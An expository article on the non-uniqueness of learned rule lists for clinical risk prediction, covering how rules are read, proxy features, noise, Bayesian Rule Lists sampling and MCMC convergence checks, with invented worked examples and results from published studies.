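# Non-uniqueness of learned rule lists: why several equally accurate lists can fit the same clinical data, and what that means for interpretability

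## Rule lists in clinical prediction and what "not unique" means

A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules that ends in a default prediction. Applied to a patient's record, it gives a risk, such as the chance of a stroke within the next year. In 1987 Ronald Rivest published an early paper on learning such lists from data. Since about 2015, several research groups have written algorithms that learn them from hospital and insurance records, largely in the hope that doctors will trust a model they can read. Many lists with different rules often predict about equally well on the same set of patients, but the reader usually sees only one of them.

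### Reading a list from the top

Here is an invented list for 1,000 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely.

| Rule | Patients captured | Strokes within a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| If previous stroke | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Else if age 75 or over and hypertension | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Else if diabetes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Else (default) | 550 | 11 | 2% |

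The reader starts at the top of the list and stops at the first line that fits the patient. The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, and a rule captures a patient when its antecedent is the first in the list that the patient satisfies. The second line captures an 80-year-old with hypertension and diabetes but no earlier stroke, so the prediction is 8%, and the diabetes doesn't affect it.

The risk on each line is the number of strokes among the captured patients divided by the number captured. The third line therefore gives the risk only for patients with diabetes whom the two upper lines did not capture. Suppose that 240 of the 1,000 patients have diabetes and that 28 of those had a stroke, which is about 12%. The two upper lines have already captured 140 of them, including 23 of the 28 who had a stroke, so the third line describes the remaining 100. Reading it as "diabetes carries a 5%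 risk" understates the risk by more than a factor of two. If the diabetes rule is moved to the top, its figure becomes 12% for the same 1,000 patients. The figure for a previous stroke falls from 20% to 13%, because the diabetes line now captures 40 patients who have both conditions.

In published lists too, a rule can mislead when read alone, because it applies only to patients who matched no earlier rule. *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* (Charlton, Poon and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 1,018 UK patients, and one of its lists has eleven rules and a default. The sixth rule gives patients with a metastasis and no midline shift (no displacement of the brain's centre line) a 31.6% chance of surviving more than a year. The tenth gives patients with no midline shift an 84.1% chance. The tenth figure is higher because earlier rules have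 already covered the patients with a metastasis and no shift, as well as those with the poorest scores for everyday functioning. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) includes a list for breast masses in which an irregular shape at age 60 or over means an 85% risk of malignancy. Three lines further down, an irregular shape with no age given means a 63% risk. Everyone aged 60 or over with an irregular mass has already matched the first rule, so the later one applies only to younger patients.

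### Antecedents, support and how to score a list

Most of these algorithms work on binary features, which are facts about a patient that are either true or false. Diabetes is already binary, but age must first be split into ranges, such as "over 60" and "60 or under". A separate program then collects every combination of features that has few enough conditions and applies to enough patients. The learner only has to select and order these combinations, called pre-mined antecedents. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, introduced Bayesian Rule Lists, an algorithm that gives every possible list a probability. They started from 4,146 drugs and medical conditions plus age and gender, and allowed at most two conditions per antecedent. They set the minimum support, the share of patients an antecedent must apply to, at 10%, which left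 a little over 2,100 antecedents. An antecedent that misses the threshold cannot appear in any list, even if it would have predicted the outcome well for the few patients who satisfy it.

Support, unfortunately, has more than one meaning. Usually it is the share of all patients who satisfy an antecedent. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, also define support within a list, which counts only the patients whom the rule captures:

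$$\mathrm{supp}(p_k \mid d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{cap}(x_n, p_k \mid d)$$

Here *N* is the number of patients, and cap equals 1 if antecedent *p_k* is the first in list *d* that patient *x_n* satisfies, and 0 otherwise. In the invented list, diabetes has a support of 24% and a support within the list of 10%. Charlton and colleagues use a third version of support, the share of all patients who satisfy the antecedent and have the outcome (2.8% for diabetes and stroke). They pair it with confidence, the share of patients satisfying the antecedent who have the outcome. Confidence for diabetes is the 12% given above, so a rule's confidence is the risk that would be listed for it if it came first.

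Researchers mostly compare whole lists by two scores, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the prediction is right, given a cut-off that turns risks into a yes or a no. It is a poor guide for rare outcomes. In Letham and colleagues' data, 14% of patients had a stroke, so a model that predicts "no stroke" for everyone is 86% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the invented list scores 0.74. AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it.

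A rule list tends to score better on the patients it was fitted to than on new ones, so researchers use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k equal parts, or folds, fit the model to all but one, score it on the one held out, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. The reported accuracy or AUC is the average over the k rounds. Five folds produce five lists, and any two of these share three quarters of their training patients. Both Letham and colleagues and Charlton and colleagues print the list from one fold in the main text and put the other four in an appendix or supplement. Readers can easily miss that the reported score is an average over all five lists rather than the score of the printed one.

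### The familiar alternative: CHADS2

Doctors already use models small enough to fit on a card. CHADS2, the best-known early stroke score for atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). Gage, Waterman and colleagues tested it on 1,733 Medicare patients who were not taking the blood thinner warfarin in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001). The stroke rate rose from 1.9 per 100 patient-years at a score of 0 to 18.2 at a score of 6, and the c statistic, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.82.

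Cardiologists have since moved to descendants of CHADS2, but they still add up points. According to MDCalc, a publisher of medical calculators, the 2024 European guideline uses a score of 2 or more on one descendant, CHA2DS2-VA, to indicate elevated risk when doctors decide whether to start anticoagulants. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* for its 2026 atrial fibrillation measures includes documenting a validated stroke risk score every year.

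A rule list could replace the point score on the card, but it works differently. In CHADS2 every factor adds its points regardless of the others, so an 80-year-old with an earlier stroke, hypertension and diabetes scores 5. In the invented list the same patient matches the first rule, so age, hypertension and diabetes don't affect the prediction. A rule list gives a reason that takes no arithmetic, and it can treat a combination of conditions as more than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and Rudin add that the order of the rules can match the way a physician works, checking for the gravest conditions first; in their falling rule lists the risk has to decrease from one rule to the next. These advantages depend on the list staying short. Angelino and colleagues take about ten rules as a rough upper limit for a list that people can still interpret.

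There is decent evidence that such lists predict well enough. Letham and colleagues learned theirs from 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation. One of the resulting lists has six rules and a default. Its estimated risk of stroke within a year ranges from 58.9% for patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) to 4.6% for patients aged 70 or under who meet none of the earlier conditions. Across the five folds, the single lists averaged an AUC of 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS2 and 0.774 for random forests, which combine hundreds of trees and which nobody can read. The comparison with CHADS2 slightly favours the lists, because they were tested on held-out patients from the same database they were learned from, while CHADS2 was developed on other data. CHADS2's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.721 in this database, which shows how much an AUC depends on the population.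 Charlton and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap between readable and black-box models in their brain tumour data, where two kinds of rule list reached 76% and 78% accuracy and the three black-box models reached about 81%.

The case for rule lists depends on their being readable. It loses most of its strength if readers cannot tell what they can justifiably conclude from the rules.

### Rewording, non-uniqueness and instability

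Late in their paper, Letham and colleagues write that interpretable models are "generally not unique (stable)", that there may be many equally good ones, and that it is not clear in advance which one the algorithm will return. Charlton and colleagues repeat the point for their brain tumour lists. Non-uniqueness and instability are different problems, though the parenthesis makes them look like the same one. A third, much milder problem is often grouped with them.

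The mild form of non-uniqueness is rewording, where two lists look different but give every possible patient the same prediction. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper on explaining interpretable models, contains a list over five yes-or-no features, with five rules, one of which has five conditions, and a default. The whole list is equivalent to a single rule: predict yes if the first two features are both true, otherwise no. This equivalence holds only because the rules output yes or no. If each rule gave a risk estimated from its own patients, the long version could show four different figures for people with both features, and the two lists would no longer be equivalent. Lists that give risks can be safely reworded by swapping two neighbouring rules that no patient can satisfy together, such as one for age under 50 and one for age over 80. Reordering rules that overlap can change the predictions,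 as the diabetes example showed.

Counting reworded versions of the same model separately can greatly inflate the number of "different" models. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) examined decision trees, which are closely related to rule lists (any tree can be rewritten as a list, and every list is a tree). In a breast cancer data set of 569 masses, they found about 24,000 trees whose error, with a penalty for size, came within a small margin of the best. Only about 4,700 of these differed in their predictions, and the other four fifths were rewordings. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast test for whether two trees are equivalent. It searches for a path in each tree that the same patient could follow, where the two paths end in different predictions. If no such pair exists, the trees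 are equivalent.

Rewording is therefore harmless for a patient with a complete record, but McTavish and colleagues point out that it can matter when a test result is missing. Suppose a model predicts disease only if two tests are both positive. If the first result is missing and the second is negative, the prediction is already "no disease", but a reader who has to start with the first test can't reach it. The wording also affects which tests a clinic pays for and some measures of how much each variable matters.

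In the strict sense, non-uniqueness means that equally good lists disagree about patients. For example, the third rule of the invented list could use "heart failure" instead of "diabetes". If heart failure also picks out 100 of the 650 patients who get past the second rule, again with 5 strokes among them, every number in the table stays the same, so the two lists have identical accuracy and AUC. But if only 30 of those patients have both conditions, the original list gives a 5% risk to the 70 with diabetes alone and a 2% risk to the 70 with heart failure alone, while the new list does the reverse. If the clinic treats everyone at 3% or above, the choice of list decides whether each of these 140 people is treated, and the data give no reason to prefer either list. Exact ties like this are rare outside invented examples, but near ties are common, and statisticians call this abundance of good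 models the Rashomon effect.

A learner is unstable if changing a few patients, or only the random seed, can make it return a different list. Near ties make this likely, since one more stroke among the heart failure patients is enough to change which list it chooses. But instability and non-uniqueness can occur separately. An algorithm with no random element always returns the same list from the same data, even if a hundred others do equally well. Fixing the random seed likewise makes the output repeatable but does not remove the ties. CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, also proves that no list built from the given antecedents scores better on its training objective. That proof does not show how many lists score almost as well. A learner can also be unstable when one list is clearly the best, because a poor search can get stuck in different places on different runs and return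 lists of unequal quality.

Letham and colleagues see an advantage in having several lists because the user can choose between models, and Charlton and colleagues see one because the extra lists reveal more about how the features relate. A doctor who has one list on a card gets neither benefit. Some of what is on the card is true whatever other lists exist. For example, among these 1,000 patients, the 100 with a previous stroke had 20 strokes. But the doctor cannot safely infer that diabetes matters for stroke and heart failure does not, since an equally good list supports the opposite. It is harder to know what to conclude about an individual patient's risk when one list puts it at 5% and an equally accurate list puts it at 2%.

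## Why different rules can fit the same patients equally well

Different rule lists can fit the same clinical records almost equally well for several reasons. There are far more possible lists than patients, many features identify almost the same patients, the order of the rules is partly arbitrary, and an outcome such as stroke depends heavily on chance.

### Far more lists than patients

Letham and colleagues had about 2,200 antecedents in their stroke data. These can form about $10^{10}$ ordered lists of three rules (2,200 × 2,199 × 2,198) and about $10^{20}$ lists of six, the length of the list they printed. The number of decision trees grows similarly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four for only 20 features.

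Some ties follow from counting alone. There are about $10^{20}$ six-rule lists, but a list that answers yes or no for 12,586 patients can only make between 0 and 12,586 errors, so on average nearly $10^{16}$ lists share each possible total. These ties needn't occur among the best lists, since most lists are useless. For trees, Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even if five percentage points of extra error are allowed, only around $10^{-37}$ per cent of all trees are near-optimal. But a tiny share of a very large number can still be large. If only one six-rule list in a billion came close to the best, there would be about $10^{11}$ of them.

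In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) argued that many different models come close to the best accuracy. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted variables, in which the analyst wants the best five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five. The analyst usually keeps the set with the smallest squared error, although many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman illustrated this with three equations that would lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the last uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

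Breiman saw the same thing in experiments. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He argued that discarding variables makes the problem worse, because an analyst who cuts a model from 15 variables to four may well get a different four after a slight change in the data. Rule lists have this problem because they are short. A list of six rules leaves out nearly everything that helps predict the outcome, and many different choices of what to leave out reduce accuracy by about the same amount.

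### Two features that mark nearly the same patients

A claims database can record one illness in several ways, such as a general diagnosis, a more specific one, and the drug that treats it. In the printed stroke list, the lines for hemiplegia, cerebrovascular disorder and transient ischaemic attack all point to a history of stroke. Features that mark nearly the same patients are proxies for one another, and a learner can swap one for another with little or no loss of accuracy.

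In an invented dataset of 200 patients, two features, A and B, might be a diagnosis and the drug doctors usually prescribe for it. One list has the single rule "if A, high risk" and a default of low risk. The other list uses B instead of A.

| Group | Patients | Events | Actual rate | Risk from "if A" | Risk from "if B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 30 | 75% | 68% | 68% |
| Only A | 10 | 4 | 40% | 68% | 12% |
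| Only B | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% | 68% |
| Neither | 140 | 14 | 10% | 12% | 12% |

The rule "if A" applies to 50 patients, 34 of whom had events, so their risk is 68%. The default applies to the other 150, 18 of whom had events, so their risk is 12%. The list wrongly labels 16 patients as high risk and 18 as low risk, so it makes 34 errors and is 83% accurate. All these figures stay the same if B replaces A.

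A learner that looks at probabilities instead of errors can't separate the two lists either. In Letham and colleagues' method, with their default settings, the fit of a list *d* to the outcomes is proportional to

$$\prod_j \frac{N_{j1}!\; N_{j0}!}{(N_{j1}+N_{j0}+1)!}$$

where $N_{j1}$ and $N_{j0}$ are the numbers of captured patients with and without the event on line *j*, and the default counts as a line. The formula contains nothing but these counts. Both lists have 34 and 16 on one line and 18 and 132 on the other, so their likelihoods are equal.

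They still classify 20 patients differently, and each list misclassifies ten of the 20. When two yes-or-no lists disagree about a patient, exactly one of them is right, so two equally accurate lists must each misclassify half of the patients they disagree on, which is no better than chance. The disputed group can also be large. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) prints two short lists for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The lists have no rule in common and are 62.5% and 60.9% accurate, and they disagree about 32.5% of the defendants.

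### Whether the learner picks a longer list

A longer list could give each of the four groups its own risk: if A and B, 75%; else if A, 40%; else if B, 40%; else 10%. This would remove the disagreement over the 20 patients. Whether a learner returns this list depends on how it measures improvement and how heavily it penalizes each extra rule.

CORELS, from Angelino and colleagues, minimises the share of errors plus a fixed penalty for every rule. It outputs only yes or no, so groups with 40% and 10% risk both get "no". The longer list and the single rule "if A and B" each make 32 errors, but the longer list incurs three penalties instead of one, so CORELS would never return it, however small the penalty. If antecedents with two conditions are allowed, CORELS will select "if A and B" over either of the original rules because of a difference of two patients. All 20 patients in the disputed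 group are then classified as low risk, which is a third answer for that group.

Separating a 40% risk from a 10% one does improve a list's fit in Letham and colleagues' learner. By the formula above, the 200 outcomes are about 18 times as probable under the longer list as under "if A". But the prior, the probability that the learner assigns to each list before using any outcomes, has to be spread over every antecedent that could fill a line. With 2,200 antecedents, two extra rules reduce a list's prior probability by a factor on the order of a million. The learner would therefore keep a one-rule list, with no basis for choosing A over B.

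### Rule order

The $10^{20}$ lists of six rules include all 720 orderings of each set of six rules. Some reorderings don't change any predictions. For example, Angelino and colleagues print a list for predicting reoffending in which all three rules predict "yes", so putting them in any of their six possible orders leaves every defendant's prediction unchanged.

Even when reordering the rules changes the predictions, the score often stays similar. In the invented list for atrial fibrillation, moving the diabetes rule to the top changes the risk given to 450 of the 1,000 patients, everyone outside the default, but lowers the AUC only from 0.74 to 0.72. In the printed stroke list, two neighbouring rules give almost the same risk: 15.8% for a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction, then 16.0% for an altered state of consciousness over the age of 60. Swapping them would probably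 change very little for any patient, so the data give little basis for choosing which comes first. A doctor who reads the order as a ranking of importance would be reading too much into it.

### Noisy outcomes

Two patients with identical records can differ in whether they have a stroke, and clerks sometimes record an outcome wrongly. Researchers call both noise. A simple model of it flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability $\rho$. A list that had an error rate of $L$ on the clean outcomes then has an expected error rate of

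$$\rho + (1-2\rho)L.$$

Suppose one list misclassifies 10% of patients and another misclassifies 14%. If a quarter of the outcomes flip at random, the error rates become 30% and 32%. The gap has halved, so someone willing to give up two points of accuracy must now count both lists as good.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tested the effect of noise on 12 data sets. They flipped up to 25% of the outcomes at random, repeated this 25 times at each noise level, and counted all the near-optimal decision trees of limited depth each time. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. In all but two data sets, the trees also disagreed more with one another. The researchers think those two were exceptions probably because they already had a lot of noise. Rule lists are a special kind of decision tree, so they should behave in much the same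 way.

Semenova and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Noise makes a model perform worse on new patients than on the training patients, analysts notice this in cross-validation and switch to simpler models, and a larger fraction of the simpler models are good. This is weaker evidence for non-uniqueness than the experiment, because a larger fraction of a smaller class may still be fewer models. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments. Another of their results, which bears more directly on patients, caps the average share of people on whom two near-optimal models can disagree. The cap rises with the error of the best model. If near-optimal means an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's, the cap is about 13% when the best model errs on 5% of people and about 40% when it errs on 25%.

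Noise in the outcomes also creates new proxies, because it brings features closer together in predictive value and lets more of them stand in for the best one. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, proved that strong features lose predictive value faster than weak ones when outcomes flip at random. In a large data set with equal numbers of events and non-events, randomly flipping a fifth of the outcomes lowers an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.68 and one of 0.70 to about 0.62.

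Boner and colleagues also showed that noise shortens the lists. Suppose a learner such as CORELS charges a penalty of $\lambda$ per rule. On average over the random flips, its best list for the noisy data is the one it would choose on clean data with a penalty of $\lambda/(1-2\rho)$. If a quarter of the outcomes flip, the effective penalty doubles. A higher penalty makes the list less likely to include extra rules that would separate overlapping groups. In a small sample, the actual flips may differ a good deal from the average, so the formula is only a rough guide.

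Medical prediction is noisy because whether someone falls ill within a year depends on much that no record contains. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), noisy data tend to have large sets of good models that range from complex to simple, so a readable model can often match a black box. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that problems without noise may not show the effect to the same extent. A doctor who gets a six-rule list that predicts nearly as well as a random forest should therefore expect other six-rule lists to do so too.

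Letham and colleagues' experiment with noughts and crosses is a useful contrast because the task, telling from a finished board whether X had won, involves no chance. X can complete a line in exactly eight ways, and in all five folds their algorithm returned a list that contained all eight and made no errors. The eight rules can be put in any of 40,320 orders, but the order doesn't change how any board is classified.

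### Whether more data cures the problem

A sample of patients gives only a rough ranking of rule lists. CHADS2 is a fixed score, yet its AUC in Letham and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of 0.014 across the five folds, and 0.035 among the 4,218 men alone. This variation comes entirely from which patients landed in which fold, and it is large compared with the differences in AUC between good lists.

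Two lists scored on the same patients share much of this luck, so comparing them directly is more precise. But only the patients they disagree about help show which list is better. Suppose two lists disagree about 10% of patients, and the better one is right for 52% of those. Its advantage reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 disputed patients. That requires about 25,000 patients in all, twice as many as in the stroke data. If the lists disagree about only 1% of patients, the total rises to 250,000. The more often two lists agree, the more data it takes to choose between them, although the choice also affects fewer people.

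*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports a 2023 proof by Paes and colleagues that the Rashomon effect is inevitable when a learner has finite data. The effect may still fade as the data grow, and a simulation in Letham and colleagues' 2015 paper seems to support this. They generated 100 rules, each of which applied to any given observation with probability one half, independently of the others. They arranged five randomly chosen rules in a list, added a default, and gave each line its own risk. They used this true list to generate the outcomes. They made 100 data sets at each of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 observations, and ran their learner on all 600.

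They scored the results by edit distance, the number of antecedents one has to add, remove or replace to turn one list into another. As the number of observations grew, the average distance between the learner's lists and the true list fell, and the learner's probability concentrated on the true list. Part of the reason is that each rule then has more observations to support it. The top rule captures half of the observations, the next a quarter, and the fifth about one in 32. The fifth rule therefore captures about three observations out of 100, but about 156 out of 5,000.

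This shows that the algorithm works when there is a single right answer to find. Clinical data are harder for several reasons. The simulated rules were independent, so none was a proxy for another. Any two of them agree on about half the observations by chance, while A and B in the example above agree on 180 patients out of 200. Replacing a true rule with a wrong one in the simulation misdirects about half the observations that reach its line, and the loss of fit soon becomes apparent, whereas replacing A with B did not worsen the fit. The simulated risks were also unusually clear-cut. Letham and colleagues drew them from a distribution that puts about 41% of risks below 10% or above 90%, whereas no line of the printed stroke list comes near 90%. The algorithm also had 100 candidate rules to search instead of 2,200.

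Most importantly, the simulation had a true list, built from rules the learner could use, whereas strokes in real patients don't follow a list of six conditions. A short list for real patients is an approximation, and several approximations can be about equally far from the truth. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect partly by whether the learner could represent the truth. Ties that come from small samples and noise shrink as data accumulate, but those caused by the analyst's choice to restrict the kind of model, for instance to a few readable rules, may remain even with more patients of the same kind.

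Parikh also lists causes that persist however large the sample, including unmeasured variables. Unmeasured variables matter most for questions about cause and effect. For prediction alone, they act as noise, and enough data would determine the risk for patients with any given record, but a short list can't express all those risks. Unlimited data would also settle ties that come from sampling, by showing exactly how much less accurate each list is than the best one. But anyone who considers half a point of accuracy negligible could still choose any list within that margin.

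The example with A and B shows both outcomes. If the sample grows from 200 patients to 2,000 in the same proportions, the evidence for the longer list over "if A" rises from a factor of 18 to more than $10^{19}$. That easily outweighs the prior, so Letham and colleagues' learner would now give the disputed patients, who number 200 instead of 20, their own lines and a risk of 40%. The data would still not favor A over B, but the learner would no longer have to choose between them. The extra patients don't help a learner that outputs yes or no and may use only one condition per rule, because "if A" and "if B" would each still misclassify 17% of patients, however large the sample.

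## How a learner searches for a list and which one it returns

When several lists fit equally well, the one a doctor receives depends on how the learner searches and how it chooses a single result. Bayesian Rule Lists samples randomly from the probable lists and then picks one. Other learners search for the list with the best score, and CORELS can prove that it has found it. Each procedure has some way of breaking ties, usually one unrelated to the patients.

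### What makes a list probable

For Bayesian Rule Lists, Letham and colleagues mined the antecedents with FP-Growth. Any other exhaustive mining program would return the same collection, so this step involves no randomness for a given set of patients.

The prior treats each list as if someone had built it by drawing lots. The builder draws the number of rules, *m*, from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, cut off at the number of antecedents available. For each rule, the builder draws the number of conditions from another Poisson distribution, with parameter $\eta$, and then picks one unused antecedent of that size, all of them being equally likely. The prior probability of a list *d* is therefore

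$$p(d) = p(m \mid \lambda)\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(c_j \mid \eta)\,\frac{1}{n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of conditions in rule *j* and $n_j$ is the number of unused antecedents of that size. The user sets $\lambda$ to the list length they expect (it has nothing to do with the penalty in CORELS, which has the same symbol) and $\eta$ to the number of conditions they expect in a rule.

For the stroke data, Letham and colleagues chose $\lambda = 3$ and $\eta = 1$. With these settings, the prior probability is 22% that a list has three rules and 5% that it has six. Yet all five of their lists had six rules and a default, so the data outweighed the prior, which favored shorter lists.

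The prior gives antecedents of the same size equal chances, so it does not favour one proxy over another of that size. If a diagnosis and the drug that treats it are both single conditions, swapping one for the other does not change the prior, and neither does reordering the rules. Proxies of different sizes have different chances. Suppose 200 antecedents have one condition and 2,000 have two. With $\eta = 1$ and a limit of two conditions, a particular single condition has a 1 in 300 chance of filling a line and a particular pair has a 1 in 6,000 chance, so the single condition is 20 times as likely. Wang and Rudin use a similar prior for falling rule lists but let the user attach a weight to each antecedent. A clinic could use the weights to favour whichever proxy its doctors can check more easily. Wang and Rudin gave all antecedents the same weight in their experiments.

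The other ingredient is the fit to the outcomes. The true risk on a line is unknown, so the learner averages the probability of the observed outcomes over every risk the line could have. The result is the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid d) \propto \prod_{j}\frac{\prod_{l}\Gamma(N_{jl}+\alpha_l)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_{l}(N_{jl}+\alpha_l)\right)}$$

This formula generalizes the factorial formula used earlier for the lists with A and B, and $N_{jl}$ is again the number of patients on line *j* with outcome *l*. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$. Each $\alpha_l$ works like adding $\alpha_l$ imaginary patients with outcome *l* to every line, and Letham and colleagues set every $\alpha_l$ to 1.

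Even before the prior is applied, the likelihood rises when a rule separates patients by outcome and can fall when it doesn't. If five of ten patients had a stroke and all ten are on one line, the likelihood of their outcomes is 1 in 2,772. A rule that puts the five stroke patients on one line and the other five on another raises this to 1 in 36. A useless rule that splits the group into two strokes out of five and three out of five lowers it slightly, to 1 in 3,600.

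The prior times the likelihood is proportional to the posterior, which is the probability of each list given the data.

### Walking from list to list

No computer can score all $10^{20}$ lists of six rules, so Letham and colleagues sample from the posterior with a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. A "chain" starts from a random list drawn from the prior. At each step, the algorithm proposes to move one antecedent to another position, add an unused one, or remove one, with equal chances for the three. It accepts the proposed list *d\** in place of the current list *d* with probability

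$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(d^* \mid \mathbf{y})\,Q(d \mid d^*)}{p(d \mid \mathbf{y})\,Q(d^* \mid d)}\right)$$

where $Q(d^* \mid d)$ is the chance of proposing *d\** from *d*. The *Q* terms correct for the fact that some changes are easier to propose than to undo. From a list of six rules with 2,200 antecedents, for example, there are 15,358 possible additions but only seven ways to remove a rule afterwards. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability.

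"Long enough" can be very long when lists are tied, because the algorithm has no step that replaces one antecedent with another. In the invented data set of 200 patients, a chain at the list "if A" could reach "if B" by removing A and then adding B, but removing A makes the outcomes more than $10^{11}$ times less probable, so the algorithm practically never accepts that step. The other route is to add B beside A and remove A later. The algorithm readily accepts this addition, but with 2,200 antecedents it proposes B only about once in 6,600 steps.

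In four of the five folds of the stroke data, Letham and colleagues ran their chains for 50,000 steps and discarded the first half. In the remaining 25,000 steps, a chain on the invented data would propose adding B about four times. After about half of these additions, it would remove B again instead of A, so it would switch lists about twice, and some chains would never switch. Although the two lists have equal posterior probability, a single chain could easily stay on one of them for nearly all its steps. In a real list, several rules may have to change together, which takes even longer.

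### The point-estimate list

The sampler produces thousands of lists, but a doctor can use only one. The lists can't be summarised by their mean, as statisticians often do with a posterior, because an "if diabetes" rule and an "if heart failure" rule have no average. Letham and colleagues instead average two properties of the sampled lists, their length and their average number of conditions per rule. They keep the sampled lists whose values match these averages after rounding up or down, and return the one with the highest posterior probability.

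Letham and colleagues prefer a list of typical length to the single most probable list, which tends to be too short. There are far more long lists than short ones, so the prior gives each long list a smaller share of the probability. Suppose one three-rule list has 2% of the posterior probability and 9,800 six-rule lists have 0.01% each. The most probable list has three rules, although there is a 98% probability that the right number is six. Their method returns a six-rule list, which is more typical in length, but its particular rules are not representative because thousands of other six-rule lists are just as probable.

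The requirement on rule size probably had no effect in the stroke data. Each antecedent had at most two conditions, so the average was always between one and two, and the rounded range included every list. In practice, length and posterior probability determined which list the learner returned.

Chance affects which list the algorithm returns, because the random seed determines the starting lists, the proposals and which proposals the algorithm accepts. The length of the run also matters, because the algorithm can only return a list that some chain has visited. The split into folds changes the available antecedents. Letham and colleagues mined them again for each fold and got between 2,162 and 2,240. With about 10,070 training patients and a 10% threshold, an antecedent must apply to about 1,007 patients to qualify, so moving a few patients between folds can rule out an antecedent near this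 cutoff.

### The convergence check and its blind spot

To decide when to stop, Letham and colleagues ran three chains from independent starting lists and compared them with R-hat, a statistic that Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992. It takes some number recorded at every step and compares its variation between chains with its variation within them:

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{B}{nW}}$$

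Here *n* is the number of steps kept per chain, *W* is the average variance within a chain, and *B/n* is the variance of the chains' means. A value near 1 means the chains look alike. Letham and colleagues required a value below 1.05. Most folds met this requirement by 50,000 steps, but one needed 100,000.

They recorded the logarithm of the posterior density, which scores a list but doesn't show which rules are in it. If one chain stays around "if A" and another around "if B", their scores have the same mean and R-hat is close to 1. The chains pass the check even though they give different predictions for 20 of the 200 patients. Lists with slightly different scores can pass too, since at an R-hat of 1.05 the standard deviation of the chains' means can be almost a third of the standard deviation within a chain. *The Traceplot Thickens* (Duttweiler, Klus and colleagues, 2024) describes this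 as a general flaw of checks based on the posterior or the likelihood, which cannot distinguish separate regions, called modes, that have similar scores.

Recording whether each antecedent is in the list does not quite solve the problem, because if A is always present in one chain and always absent in the other, the variance within both chains is zero and R-hat is undefined. Duttweiler and colleagues instead choose a reference point, record the distance from it at every step, and apply the usual checks to those distances. For rule lists, the distance could be the number of antecedents to add, remove or replace. The lists "if A" and "if B" are equally far from an empty list, but their distances from "if A" are 0 and 1. The result can therefore depend on the reference, so it is sensible to repeat the check with the best list from each chain as the reference. Duttweiler and colleagues also tried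 a related method, which orders all the samples by their distances from one another, on five chains sampling networks of 15 variables. A plot of one possible connection was almost uninformative, whereas the distance-based plot showed that one chain was exploring a different region from the rest.

For a clinic, the most relevant comparison is between individual patients' predicted risks. In the invented data, the predicted risk for the ten patients with only A is 68% in one chain and 12% in the other. Comparing risks also ignores harmless rewording, which a distance between lists would count as a difference.

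Mapping the modes takes more than three chains. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, calculate R-hat for every pair of chains and link the pairs that agree. Groups of linked chains correspond to different modes. A chain with no links might have found its own mode or might have failed to settle, so each mode needs at least two chains to confirm it, and two modes need at least four. If chains are equally likely to land in any mode, an average of 0.06 chains out of eight will be isolated when there are two modes, and 1.7 when there are five. Gu and colleagues tested their graph on models with continuous parameters. With rule lists, it could still miss differences between equally probable lists if the user gave it only the log posterior.

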